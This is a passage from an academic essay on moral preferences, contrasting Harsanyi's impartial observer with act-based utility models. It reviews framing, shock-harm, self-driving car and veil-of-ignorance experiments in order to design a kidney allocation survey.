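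Harsanyi replies that human beings have much the same basic psychology. He thinks we can reasonably assume that another person would react to a situation much as we would, once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. He concedes that nobody can test this directly, but argues that we rely on the same assumption whenever we believe that other people have feelings. In his view, we often have to compare people anyway. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody must decide who needs it most, however poor their judgement.

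Mongin rejects the conclusion even if observers know all the relevant laws of psychology. Two observers might make identical predictions of how satisfied the banker and the shoemaker will be, yet disagree about whose life they would rather have, because a prediction about satisfaction is not a preference. This seems right, but it does not rule out eliciting impartial rankings, because each observer can still average over everyone's position, using her own view of what each position is worth. Two respondents can therefore disagree without either being selfish or misinformed, so a hospital would have to combine their rankings instead of looking for the single correct one.

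### Duties to children and patients

By Harsanyi's definition, a mother who puts her own child first expresses a personal preference, because an ethical preference gives every child the same weight. Yet many mothers would say they *ought* to put their own children first. A doctor may also think she owes her patients more than she owes other doctors' patients. Sen and Williams criticise utilitarianism for neglecting people's attachments and ties, and add that Kantian ethics does the same. The objection therefore applies to any theory that identifies morality with impartiality.

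Harsanyi's theory contains a partial answer, because he wanted people to judge general rules, not individual acts, by their effects on social utility. In his example, if everyone knew that people could break a promise whenever doing so did slightly more good than keeping it, they would trust one another less and be less willing to do a service now for a reward later. An impartial observer would therefore prefer a rule that allows few exceptions. Harsanyi thought that the same reasoning supports a wider network of rights and obligations.

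One could extend this to parents and doctors. Children may do better if each has someone with a special duty to look after them, and patients may speak more openly to a doctor who puts them first. An impartial observer who could turn out to be anyone's child might then approve of a rule that requires parents to favor their own children.

Harsanyi also thought that people value some freedom from moral demands. Someone who feels like reading a novel should not have to prove that she could do nothing more useful with her time. He added a value V for free choice. If V is 5, a person may choose an activity with a social utility of 95 over one with 100. But this allowance only permits a mother to favour her child, and she may believe she has a duty to do so.

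The argument from rules produces a duty, but arguably for the wrong reason. A mother may say that she owes her daughter care because she is her daughter, not because parental care raises average utility. Sen and Williams make the general objection that utilitarians value attachments only for their effects on utility. A defender can answer that a theory may justify a duty without describing what people think when they act on it. This answer may defend Harsanyi's account of what makes a rule right, but it weakens his model as a description of how people reach their moral preferences.

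The problem could affect which answers a researcher keeps. Suppose a surgeon says that her own patient should get the kidney. A researcher who applied Harsanyi's definition to that one case would discard her answer as biased. The researcher could instead ask her whether another surgeon should favour his own patient, even if hers would then go without. If she says yes, she is applying the same rule to herself and to others, which Kant, and Harsanyi following him, required of moral judgements. If she says no and can point to no relevant difference between the cases, her first answer was probably a personal preference.

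## The view that moral preferences attach to acts and reasons, not outcomes

A surgeon may put her own patient first because she thinks it wrong to abandon someone who trusted her, even if another surgeon's patient would gain a little more from the kidney. Weighting other people's payoffs or averaging over everyone's position doesn't describe her reasoning well, because both methods start from how people fare and she may not be comparing outcomes at all.

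On another view, a moral preference is about the act itself rather than its outcome. Some economists and psychologists hold that people want to do what they think is right, and that this desire affects their choices separately from the payoffs. Some philosophers hold that a moral answer is a judgement, so the person who gives it can be mistaken and should be able to give reasons for it. One can accept the first claim without the second. Experiments can test whether people care about acts, but they are less useful for deciding whether a moral answer needs a reason.

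### A term for doing the right thing

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, propose this utility function:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μ · P(a)

Here, a is an action, π(a) is the money the person gets from it, and v is the value she places on that money. P(a) is how morally right she personally thinks the action is, and μ is how much she cares about doing what she thinks is right. Each person has her own v, μ and P. Other people's payoffs matter only if they affect what she thinks is right.

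The function can explain why List's dictators became less generous when they could also take a dollar from the recipient. Suppose a dictator with $10 values money at its face value and has a μ of 4. She rates giving $2.50 as 1 and keeping everything as 0. Giving is worth 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 and keeping is worth 10, so she gives. Once taking is possible, keeping may seem less bad by comparison. If she now rates it as 0.5, keeping is worth 10 + 2 = 12, and she keeps the money although neither payoff has changed.

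Researchers have to measure the ratings separately, because they could explain almost anything this way if they chose the ratings afterwards. Capraro and Perc describe how Krupka and Weber did this in 2013 by asking people to rate how socially appropriate each action was and paying a prize to those who matched the most common rating. Participants rated keeping the money as far less inappropriate when the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

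Those ratings show what people think others approve of, while P is a person's own standard. Capraro and Perc argue that this personal standard matters more when nobody is watching. They cite an experiment by Schram and Charness in which advice about what dictators ought to do increased their giving only if their choices were public. In another study, asking people what they personally thought was morally right raised their donations to charity by 44%. Other economists include both kinds of norm, as in a function by Bašić and Verrina that Capraro and colleagues describe, which gives separate weights to what others approve of and to the person's own standard.

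Capraro and Perc suggest estimating their function by asking participants to rate how right each action is, then regressing choices on the ratings and payoffs. This gives an average μ for the group. They note that researchers cannot reward honest reports of a personal norm the way Krupka and Weber rewarded accurate guesses about other people, because personal norms have no common answer to match.

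Experiments on lying are some of the clearest evidence that people care about more than payoffs. In the sender-receiver game, one player knows which of two options pays the other more and sends a message about it, which may be false. In some versions, a lie would benefit both players by the same amount. Anyone who cares only about money, their own or other people's, should then lie. So should someone who dislikes inequality, because the lie doesn't change the gap between the players' payoffs. Yet Capraro and Perc report that a significant proportion of senders told the truth.

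### The same payoffs under different names

Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested whether the description of an option can change what people choose. An online participant decided how much she and two passive players, B and C, would receive in cents:

| | Chooser | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option | 13 | 13 | 13 | 39 |
| Larger total | 15 | 23 | 13 | 51 |

Some of the 498 participants read that everyone started with 13 cents and that they could "be nice" by choosing the larger total. The others read that the players started with 15, 23 and 13 cents, and that they could "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to make the amounts equal. Only 5.6% chose the equal option when the larger total was described as nice, but 47.2% chose it when equality was.

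Each participant also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to keep 10 cents or give it to the other person, who receives double. When equality was the "nice" choice, 49% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 23% of those who did not. When the larger total was the "nice" choice, 36% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 15% of those who chose equality, but so few chose equality that this difference could be due to chance. Capraro and Rand repeated the study with 379 people and a dictator game. Those who made the "nice" choice gave more, whichever option it was, and both differences were statistically significant.

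Generous people tended to choose whichever option Capraro and Rand had called nice, whether it was the equal one or the one with the larger total. If they had simply liked equality or large totals, they should have chosen the same option more often than others did under either label. To check whether the label changed people's moral opinions, Capraro and Rand asked another 369 people which option was morally right. About 77% named the equal option when it had the favourable label, and 86% named the larger total when the larger total had that label.

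In *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, Tappin and Capraro (2018) set out to remove two weaknesses in the design. First, the option with the larger total paid the chooser 2 cents more, so a selfish person would pick it and also keep her money in the dictator game. That alone could make people who chose equality look more generous. Second, the "nice" choice always required changing the starting payoffs, so some people may have made it because they preferred acting to doing nothing.

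Tappin and Capraro paid the chooser 13 cents either way and gave no starting payoffs. They labelled only one of the options, calling it generous, ungenerous, fair or unfair. Among the 784 people they analysed, 69% chose the larger total when the label concerned generosity and 40% when it concerned fairness. This 29-percentage-point difference is close to the 32 points Capraro and Rand found when they labelled options as more or less fair, or more or less generous. Praising one option had about the same effect as criticising the other.

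Participants may only have been taking a hint from the experimenter. Capraro and Rand accept that the label is a hint about appropriate behaviour and say they wanted to study its effect. But a person can take a hint without changing her mind about what is right, and the people who gave their moral opinions had read the same hint. The link between following the label and giving in a separate, unlabelled game is better evidence, though a wish to please the experimenter might explain both.

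People might also follow moral labels to look good to others. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin tested this in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* by varying whether another participant could see people's choices, in four experiments with 9,601 people. Capraro and Perc take the results as evidence that people have largely internalised the preferences the labels appeal to.

If so, those preferences are surprisingly easy to redirect. Capraro and Rand conclude that the moral ideal "is not individual and can be very easily manipulated", which is hard to reconcile with a term P that is supposed to express a person's own standard. This may be because equality and a larger total are both respectable aims, so a single word can change which one people favor. Calling it nice to keep everything would presumably convince far fewer people that doing so was right. If this explanation is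 right, the wording of the kidney survey would matter most when a respondent is already torn between two patients.

### What the proposer could have offered

How people judge an offer also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. Capraro and Perc describe an ultimatum game experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were more likely to reject an offer of 2 out of 10 when the proposer could have split the money equally than when his only alternative was to keep all 10. In both cases, accepting gave the responder 2 and rejecting left both players with nothing.

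*Behaving as Expected* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2010) varied what players knew about the offers available to the proposer. The players' behaviour and their opinions of what was fair both changed with this information, and proposers and responders largely agreed about which choices were fair. Bicchieri and Chavez conclude that fairness depends on beliefs about what one ought to do in a situation. Capraro and Perc count the experiment as evidence for personal norms, but Bicchieri and Chavez relate it to a theory of social norms. The agreement between proposers and responders fits a shared standard of fairness at least as well as a private one.

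Even a sincere belief about what is fair may not be impartial. Bicchieri and Chavez found a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about fairness in another bargaining experiment, reported in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*. They call it norm manipulation when a person picks the interpretation of a norm that suits her best. Her interest would then count twice in Capraro and Perc's function, once through the money and again through its influence on P.

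### A choice that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2016), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, use another test, in which they vary the probability that a choice takes effect. Suppose a dictator decides to give g out of 10 euros. With probability p the experimenter carries out her decision. Otherwise he ignores it and pays both players fixed amounts. If she cares only about payoffs, her expected utility is:

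p · u(g) + (1 − p) · u(fixed payments)

The dictator's decision does not affect the second part, so the gift that maximises u(g) is best for any p above zero. If she cares only about payoffs, she should give the same amount whether her decision is certain to count or has a one-in-five chance of counting.

Suppose she also cares about having made the right decision, even if the experimenter never carries it out. Her utility then includes a term m(g) that doesn't depend on p. As p falls, the money matters less, but m(g) matters as much as before. For example, let each euro she gives reduce her utility by 1 if the gift takes effect, and let m(g) be −0.2 times the square of the amount by which her gift falls short of 5 euros. She then does best by giving 5 − 2.5p euros, which is 2.50 if the decision is certain to count and 4.50 if it has a one-in-five chance of counting.

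A change in giving as p falls is therefore evidence of a motive besides payoffs, if people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Unchanged giving is harder to interpret, because a person who cares only about payoffs and a person who thinks she must give half whatever it costs would both keep their gifts the same. The test also cannot distinguish a person who wants to do right from one who enjoys feeling generous when it is unlikely to cost her anything.

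In a hypothetical kidney survey, p is zero, so payoffs drop out. If m(g) reflects moral conviction, such a survey might reveal it more clearly than a real decision would. But if m(g) reflects a wish to feel or appear generous, the survey would exaggerate that wish instead.

### Citizens and consumers

In all these experiments, a person's opinion about what is right is a fact about her that helps predict her behaviour. The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks this leaves out what makes the opinion moral. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. Many of them would have liked to visit the resort and few wanted to hike in the undeveloped valley, yet almost all opposed the plan.

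Sagoff's explanation is that as consumers people want things for themselves, but as citizens they judge what their community should do. This resembles Harsanyi's distinction between a personal and an impartial ranking. But Harsanyi's observer averages everyone's utility, and may well approve of the resort if most people would enjoy it. Sagoff's citizen can think it wrong to build there even if the average person would be happier. Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to ask the citizen how much she would pay to stop the resort, because her willingness to pay has no bearing on whether her claim about what is right is true.

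Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She holds that we value things in different ways, for example by using a tool or respecting a person, and that a price is suitable for only some of them. Markets also respond to what customers want regardless of their reasons. A shop, for example, will sell a mug to anyone who pays 8 euros. Anderson thinks public decisions should instead respond to reasons, which citizens can offer one another and dispute.

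Economists can fairly answer that protecting a valley costs money, whether or not anybody puts a price on the valley, and that a government has to compare this cost with other uses of the money. But citizens can consider this cost without letting willingness to pay decide the matter. If willingness to pay decided it, a rich person's opinion would usually count for more than a poor person's, although wealth does not make anyone a better judge of whether the valley should be protected.

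The kidney survey avoids part of this objection because it does not ask anyone for money, but the complaint about reasons still applies. Suppose a respondent favours patient B because he can work 30 hours a week, and explains that hard workers deserve more help. A doctor then tells her that patient A works less only because dialysis exhausts him, and she changes her answer. She does so because she has learned that one of her reasons was bad, not because her tastes have changed. A researcher who records only the two answers cannot distinguish this from a slip or a change of mood.

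Bénabou, Falk and Henkel distinguish choices that set a person's own gain against other people's from choices in which people must work out what is right. In the first kind, the moral option is the more generous one, which helps explain why dictator games rarely raise this problem. Economists have paid much less attention to the second kind. The kidney survey consists entirely of such choices, since choosing one patient is no more generous than choosing the other.

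### Can one utility function include all this?

A defender of the standard methods can accept most of the experimental evidence and still keep the utility function by adding a term for the act. Capraro and colleagues say the problem is the assumption that utility depends only on outcomes, not the idea of maximising expected utility. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes people as maximising a "rightness function", and tests this with GARP, the consistency test that Andreoni and Miller used for giving. Each participant faced 21 scenarios, in which they could contradict themselves up to 152 times.

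Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, use a function with a different moral term. In their experiment, a seller who is already better off than the buyer can gain G by selling him a defective good, which costs him L. The seller cares about the money, about the gap between their payoffs (with weight β), and about what she would expect to earn if the other person made the same choice with the roles reversed (with weight κ). Their formula implies that she sells if:

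G > κL + β(G + L)

Suppose she gains 4, the buyer loses 6 and β is 0.2. When κ is zero, the right-hand side is 2, which is less than her gain, so she sells. When κ is 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 5 and she refuses.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe described half of the decisions as sales and the other half as choices between X and Y, with the same payoffs. People chose the selfish option more often when the decision was described as a sale. The estimates of κ, the moral term, were about the same under both descriptions, but β was lower for sales. The wording thus seems to have reduced people's concern about the gap in payoffs without changing their moral concern. This complicates Capraro and Rand's explanation that wording affects choices by changing what people think is right.

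The economist Viktor Vanberg's central distinction in *On the Economics of Moral Preferences* (2008) is between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions. He argues that allowing preferences over actions changes economic theory more than it may seem, because economists normally assume that people choose actions for their results. Keswani and colleagues cite him when they say that moral preferences are meant to be impartial, but impartiality is a further requirement that a preference over actions may not meet. For example, a gang member may sincerely think it right never to inform on another member, whatever the consequences.

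Adding a term for the act is a good reply to the claim that people care about more than outcomes, but it does not answer Sagoff and Anderson, because a consistent judgement can still be a bad one. Suppose a respondent always gives the kidney to the patient of her own race. Her choices would satisfy GARP, and a researcher could describe and predict them perfectly with a rightness function, but a hospital would still have no reason to follow them.

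### What the survey has to record

For the kidney survey, the dispute makes less difference to the mathematics than one might expect. The respondent earns the same whichever patient she picks, so in Capraro and Perc's function the money cancels out:

u(A) − u(B) = μ · [P(A) − P(B)]

When researchers fit a weighted sum to her answers, they are in effect already estimating μP, or how right she thinks each choice is. But they usually let this estimate depend only on the patients' features, while the experiments suggest that her judgment also depends on how the question describes the choice.

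Wording is the easiest part to check. A researcher can randomly assign respondents to be asked who should get the kidney, who deserves it or whom they would choose, and see whether the weights differ. For example, if asking who deserves it doubles the weight on past crimes, the hospital has to decide which question it meant to ask before it uses the answers.

The survey should also record whether a choice involves acting or letting something happen. Tappin and Capraro cite evidence that people judge a harm caused by action more severely than the same harm caused by inaction. A respondent who picks B from two names on a screen may hesitate if A is next on the waiting list and she has to pass him over. A hospital that already has a waiting list needs answers to the waiting-list version, because its decision aid would change an existing order.

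Respondents' reasons are harder to use, since people may invent them afterwards or choose ones that suit them. But a researcher can test a stated reason against other answers. If a respondent says she chose patient A because he had waited longer, the researcher can show her two patients who differ only in waiting time, and then two more where a clerical error caused the longer wait. If she favours the patient who waited longer in the first pair but not in the second, she probably cares about how a patient came to wait, and a single weight per year of waiting would misrepresent her preferences.

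## Do answers change with whose harm is at stake?

A respondent to the kidney survey may answer as an onlooker, as one of the patients, or as someone who could turn out to be either. If moral preferences are ordinary preferences about other people, changing her position should only add or remove her own stake. If she has both a personal ranking and an impartial one, changing her position may change which one she uses. If she cares about acts, her answer will depend on what she would be doing and to whom, for example whether she would profit from someone else's pain. Researchers can test these predictions by changing the respondent's position while keeping the possible outcomes roughly the same.

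### The price of a shock

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, used electric shocks to vary whose harm was at stake. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, 160 adults took part in 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver. The experimenters adjusted the current so that each person found the shocks mildly painful but bearable. The decider then sat alone and made at least 150 choices between options such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider would always get the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the decider's choices.

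On average, the deciders put these prices on a shock:

| | Shock to the decider | Shock to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent it | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add it | 30p | 50p |

The deciders gave up twice as much money to spare a stranger as to spare themselves, although nobody would learn what they had chosen. A selfish decider would have given up nothing for the stranger. The same people were less generous when they could donate some of their winnings to charity, giving away only 20% on average.

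The defender of a single utility function can accommodate this, because nothing prevents the function from giving a stranger's pain more weight than the chooser's own. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, fitted such a function. Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of taking the more painful option is:

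ΔV = (1 − κ) · extra money − κ · extra shocks

The weight κ has one value for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to the receiver. The decider breaks even when the money per shock equals κ / (1 − κ). In the placebo group of one of the researchers' two drug studies, the price per shock was 35p for oneself and 44p for the other person. With money in pounds, these prices correspond to κ values of about 0.26 and 0.31. The price was again higher for shocks to the stranger in both placebo groups, but the difference was about 10p, half as large as in the original experiment. The function predicted about 85% of choices. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that a model with separate weights for self and other described the original choices best among the models the researchers compared.

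The effect also appears in an online version described in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, where participants only imagined the shocks and the money. They chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would receive the shocks and 37% when they would receive the shocks themselves. This is mildly encouraging for the kidney survey, which is also hypothetical.

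### Who gets the money

In these experiments the decider always received the money. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) varied whether the decider or another person got the money, as well as who got the shocks. The 63 participants accepted or rejected the same set of offers in four conditions. The experimenters carried out some of their decisions, and the other person was the next participant.

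This design allows a stricter test of the single function. If the chooser's own money counts 1 and the stranger's money w, and her own pain counts a and the stranger's pain b, the weight of pain relative to money should match the third column below. The last column gives Volz and colleagues' estimates, on a scale where 1 means participants were about equally sensitive to pain and money.

| Money goes to | Shocks go to | Predicted ratio | Estimated ratio |
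|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Chooser | a | Below 1 |
| Chooser | Stranger | b | About 1 |
| Stranger | Stranger | b / w | About 1 |
| Stranger | Chooser | a / w | Above 1 |

The second and third rows are about the same, so w must be close to 1, meaning that the chooser values the stranger's money about as much as her own. The fourth row should then look like the first and have the lowest ratio, but it has the highest. Participants accepted far fewer shocks to earn money for a stranger than to earn it for themselves. No fixed set of four weights gives this pattern, though the test is not conclusive, because the difference in acceptance rates between the second and third rows narrowly missed statistical significance.

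The weights in the fourth condition also did not correlate with those in the other three. Someone who gave up a lot of money to spare a stranger was no more likely than others to suffer for a stranger's profit. This is easier to explain if preferences attach to acts. Many people think they have a duty not to hurt others for money but no duty to endure pain so that a stranger can be richer. Volz and colleagues note that philosophers have sometimes called the second kind of sacrifice supererogatory, meaning praiseworthy but not required.

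In the third row, participants weighed a stranger's shocks more heavily than their own even when the stranger also got the money, so guilt about profiting from a stranger's pain can't be the whole explanation for why people spare strangers. Crockett and colleagues suggest that deciders err on the side of caution because they know how bad a shock feels to them but not how bad it feels to the receiver. If that is right, some of the apparent altruism is a response to missing information, and a decider might pay less to protect the receiver once she knew him better.

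Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people trade shocks against money they could gain and against money they could lose. With gains, participants protected the receiver more than themselves, as before. With losses, this difference disappeared, even though participants were just as uncertain about the receiver's pain. In a second study, a dose of the hormone oxytocin restored the difference and made participants more likely to see the task as harming others. People may find it more excusable to inflict pain to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

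### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

In the shock experiments, researchers ask people what they would do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) also asked what would be right. They ran six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that must either kill their passenger or run over pedestrians.

Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer for the most moral way to program a car was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

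In the third survey, 259 people imagined that they were in the car. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a family member rode with them than when they rode alone, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Yet the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the respondent and the relative was only 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that respondents who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred the car that minimises casualties. Much of the reluctance to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers may therefore come from concern for family, which Harsanyi counted among personal preferences.

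In a fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars having it, and how likely they would be to buy it. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for comfort with it in other people's cars, and 33 for likelihood of buying.

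Self-interest alone could explain the second answer. Someone who cared only about her own survival would want other people's cars to spare pedestrians, since she is sometimes a pedestrian, and her own car to spare her. The answers therefore may not show a change from an impartial ranking in the first to a personal one in the last. Bonnefon and colleagues call the result a social dilemma because everyone is tempted to let others make the sacrifice.

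The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that binds everyone. Suppose a person is equally likely to be any of the eleven people in such a crash. Her chance of surviving is 1 in 11 if all cars protect their passengers and 10 in 11 if all cars minimise casualties. Both a selfish person and an impartial one should then want the law. Yet when the researchers asked 376 people about enforcing such sacrifices, average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario. Among another 393, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Some respondents may expect to be passengers far more often than pedestrians, and others may dislike a government deciding who dies. Approving of an act as moral did not lead people to want it enforced, and a hospital could be wrong to assume that it would in its own survey.

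The surveys usually changed the question along with the respondent's position, which weakens them as a test of standpoint. "Which program is most moral?" and "How likely are you to buy this car?" differ in more than whose life is at risk. A person may be unlikely to buy any self-driving car, and respondents' low likelihood of buying even the self-protective one suggests that this was true of many of them. When only the position changed, as when a relative joined the respondent in the car, moral ratings fell but most of the approval remained.

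### Valuing an illness for oneself and for others

Health economists must also choose the respondent's position when they rate how bad an illness is, usually on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In one method, the time trade-off, the respondent imagines having the illness herself. If she considers 10 years with it as good as 9 years in full health, life with the illness is valued at 0.9.

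The person trade-off asks her to decide for others, as a planner would. One programme would save 10 people from death and restore them to full health, and another would cure some larger number of people of the illness. The researcher varies that number until she finds it hard to choose. The value of living with the illness is then:

value = 1 − (lives saved / people cured)

If she adds up health gains using her own time trade-off, each cure is worth 0.1 and each life saved is worth 1, so 100 cures should match 10 lives. Suppose she says it would take 1,000 cures. The formula then gives 0.99, which makes the illness look much milder than her first answer did. Her two answers can be consistent, because she may be willing to give up a year of her own life to be rid of the illness and still think it wrong to let 10 people die so that 100 others can be cured.

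Her standpoint may not explain the mismatch. The first method trades years within one life and the second trades people against people, so she might be reacting to the numbers. A better comparison would give her the person trade-off twice, once about 110 strangers and once about 110 patients, with an equal chance that she is any one of them. In the second version, choosing the 100 cures means accepting a 9% chance of death. If she accepts that risk for herself but still saves the 10 strangers in the first version, her standpoint has changed her answer.

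The person trade-off also assumes that respondents think the number of people saved matters. Some philosophers think it doesn't, and would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. Very few members of the public seem to agree with them. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, the overwhelming majority of respondents chose to send a lifeboat to the larger group.

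### Bystanders who divide other people's money

A respondent who decides for others can still make a real choice. The economists James Konow, Alexander Cappelen and Ingvild Almås have run experiments in which an outsider with nothing to gain divides money between other people. Researchers can compare the outsider's division with those made by people who keep part of the money. If the people with a stake claim more than an outsider would give them, they are either putting their interests ahead of their idea of fairness or adjusting that idea to suit their interests.

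Much evidence supports the second possibility. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) cites Konow's work and a study of how China and the United States should share the cost of limiting climate change. Participants from both countries thought the United States should pay more than half, but the Americans put its share only somewhat above 50%, while the Chinese put it much higher. Each group's opinion about what was fair favoured its own country.

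By contrast, participants in Charness and Rabin's study divided money in much the same way whether or not they had a stake themselves, but the stake was so small that it gave them little selfish reason to choose differently.

An experiment by Kameda and colleagues suggests that how an outsider divides money among others also reflects her own attitude to risk. *Economics of the community mechanism* reports that participants divided money among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves. Those who gave priority to the worst-off recipient tended to choose lotteries with the best worst outcome, while those who preferred the largest total took more risk for a higher return. This supports the idea that people's choices between lotteries over their own position can reveal something about what they consider fair shares. But a correlation across people does not show that anyone imposes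 as much risk on strangers as she would accept herself.

### Answering as if one could be anyone

Some researchers ask respondents to imagine being Harsanyi's observer, with an equal chance of being each person affected. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments that did this, with more than 6,000 participants. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, so that pushing gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living and not pushing a 1 in 6 chance, and said what they would want for their own sake. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise. The exercise also made participants more likely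 to favor the greater good in a medical dilemma, a self-driving car dilemma and a real donation to one of two charities.

The exercise is unlikely to work only by making people think about numbers. In a test of that explanation, 735 people considered a dilemma about a car with one passenger and nine pedestrians in its path. One group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which is impartial, and the other imagined a 9 in 10 chance, which requires the same arithmetic but favours the passenger. The first group later approved more of a car that minimises deaths. Comparing these two groups cannot show how much the impartial odds raised approval and how much the biased odds lowered it.

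The 2021 study applied the exercise to a choice much like the one between our kidney patients. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and staff are already preparing him for it, but a 25-year-old arrives moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Among the 1,256 people in the larger of two experiments, the percentages who favoured the younger patient were:

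| Age of respondent | Acceptable, without the exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted it when equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

Without the exercise, older respondents were half as likely as younger ones to approve of giving the ventilator to the younger patient, but among those who did it, age made no difference. If the older respondents had simply held a different principle, such as first come, first served, imagining themselves at 25 probably wouldn't have had so large an effect. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that self-interest influenced the answers older people gave without the exercise. But only 37 people over 60 did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. About 45% of those who did the exercise failed at least one check, compared with 13% of the others,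 who had fewer questions to answer. Including those who failed lowers approval among the over-60s who did the exercise from 62% to 55%.

The last column is harder to explain. The respondent has an even chance of being either patient, and whoever gets the ventilator lives to 80. Without it, the younger patient dies at 25 and the older one at 65. Anyone who wants a longer life should therefore choose the younger patient, however cautious she is about risk. Yet 38% of the oldest group and 17% of the youngest did not. These respondents evidently did not take the standpoint they were told to take, and may instead have kept answering from their own age or let a moral conviction decide a question about self-interest.

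The answers also differ in the other direction. Among people aged 18 to 30, 83% wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator when they imagined that they could be either patient, but only 62% of the same people then called this morally acceptable. So at least a fifth of the group did not morally approve of what they had wanted for themselves. Perhaps they thought it wrong to take the ventilator away from a man whom staff were already preparing for it. If so, people weigh their answer from behind the veil when they make a moral judgement, and that answer should not replace the judgement.

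Five studies at the AI company DeepMind seem at first to contradict these findings. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help some members of a group. In all five studies, those who did not know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off over maximising the total, according to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023). In Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, the veil of ignorance had moved people towards the greater total.

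The two results are compatible. On the footbridge, the worst outcome is death under either choice, so a cautious person can only make it less likely. With the ventilator, the option that saves more years also has the better worst case. In both cases, a cautious person would make the same choice as someone seeking the greatest total benefit, but these aims conflicted when people chose a principle for the assistant. Researchers who use the veil to elicit impartial preferences should expect the answers to depend on whether the two aims conflict in the case they present.

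Choices made behind the veil may also last longer. In a follow-up described in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, the experimenters gave participants new positions, so that some participants would now gain by switching principles. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice in three of the studies, but there was no difference in a fourth.

A veil question about the kidney cannot show whether respondents care about giving each patient a fair chance. Borah (2020), in *Individual sense of justice and Harsanyi's impartial observer*, considers two equally deserving patients, Tom and Bob, and one kidney. If a respondent is equally likely to be either man, she has a 50% chance of getting the kidney whether the hospital tosses a coin or gives it to Tom, so the veil gives her no reason to prefer the coin. Yet many people think that only the coin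 would be fair. Some even risk their own money for this kind of fairness. In experiments that Borah cites, a significant portion of participants gave a stranger a chance of winning money that they could have kept for certain.

### One ranking or two?

The car surveys and the ventilator study seem to show that people have two rankings, while a single function with different weights describes the simplest shock choices well. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the respondent's position and the question she is asked separately. Suppose a respondent, as an onlooker, would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. The researcher then asks her to imagine that she is patient B and that the kidney matters enough to her to outweigh her concern for A.

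| Position | Question | One function | Two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onlooker | Who should get it? | A | A |
| Onlooker | Whom do you want to get it? | A | A |
| Patient B | Who should get it? | B | A |
| Patient B | Whom do you want to get it? | B | B |

Only the third row separates the two explanations. If she has a single ranking, asking what should happen and asking what she wants both elicit that ranking, so her own stake affects both answers. If she also has an impartial ranking, she can say that A should get the kidney and still hope to get it herself. A defender of the single function could let its weights depend on which question the researcher asks, but that amounts to accepting that she has two rankings.

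The existing evidence on the third row is mixed. Most respondents who imagined themselves and a relative in the car still said the car should sacrifice them, as we would expect if people have two rankings. Most older respondents to the ventilator question did not favour the younger patient unless they had first imagined that they could be either patient. Harsanyi's view can explain both results, since he thought people judge impartially only when they make an effort to, but this makes his view harder to refute. It also means that asking what "should" happen is not enough to get an impartial answer from a respondent who has something to lose. Someone in patient B's position might also name patient A only to look fair.

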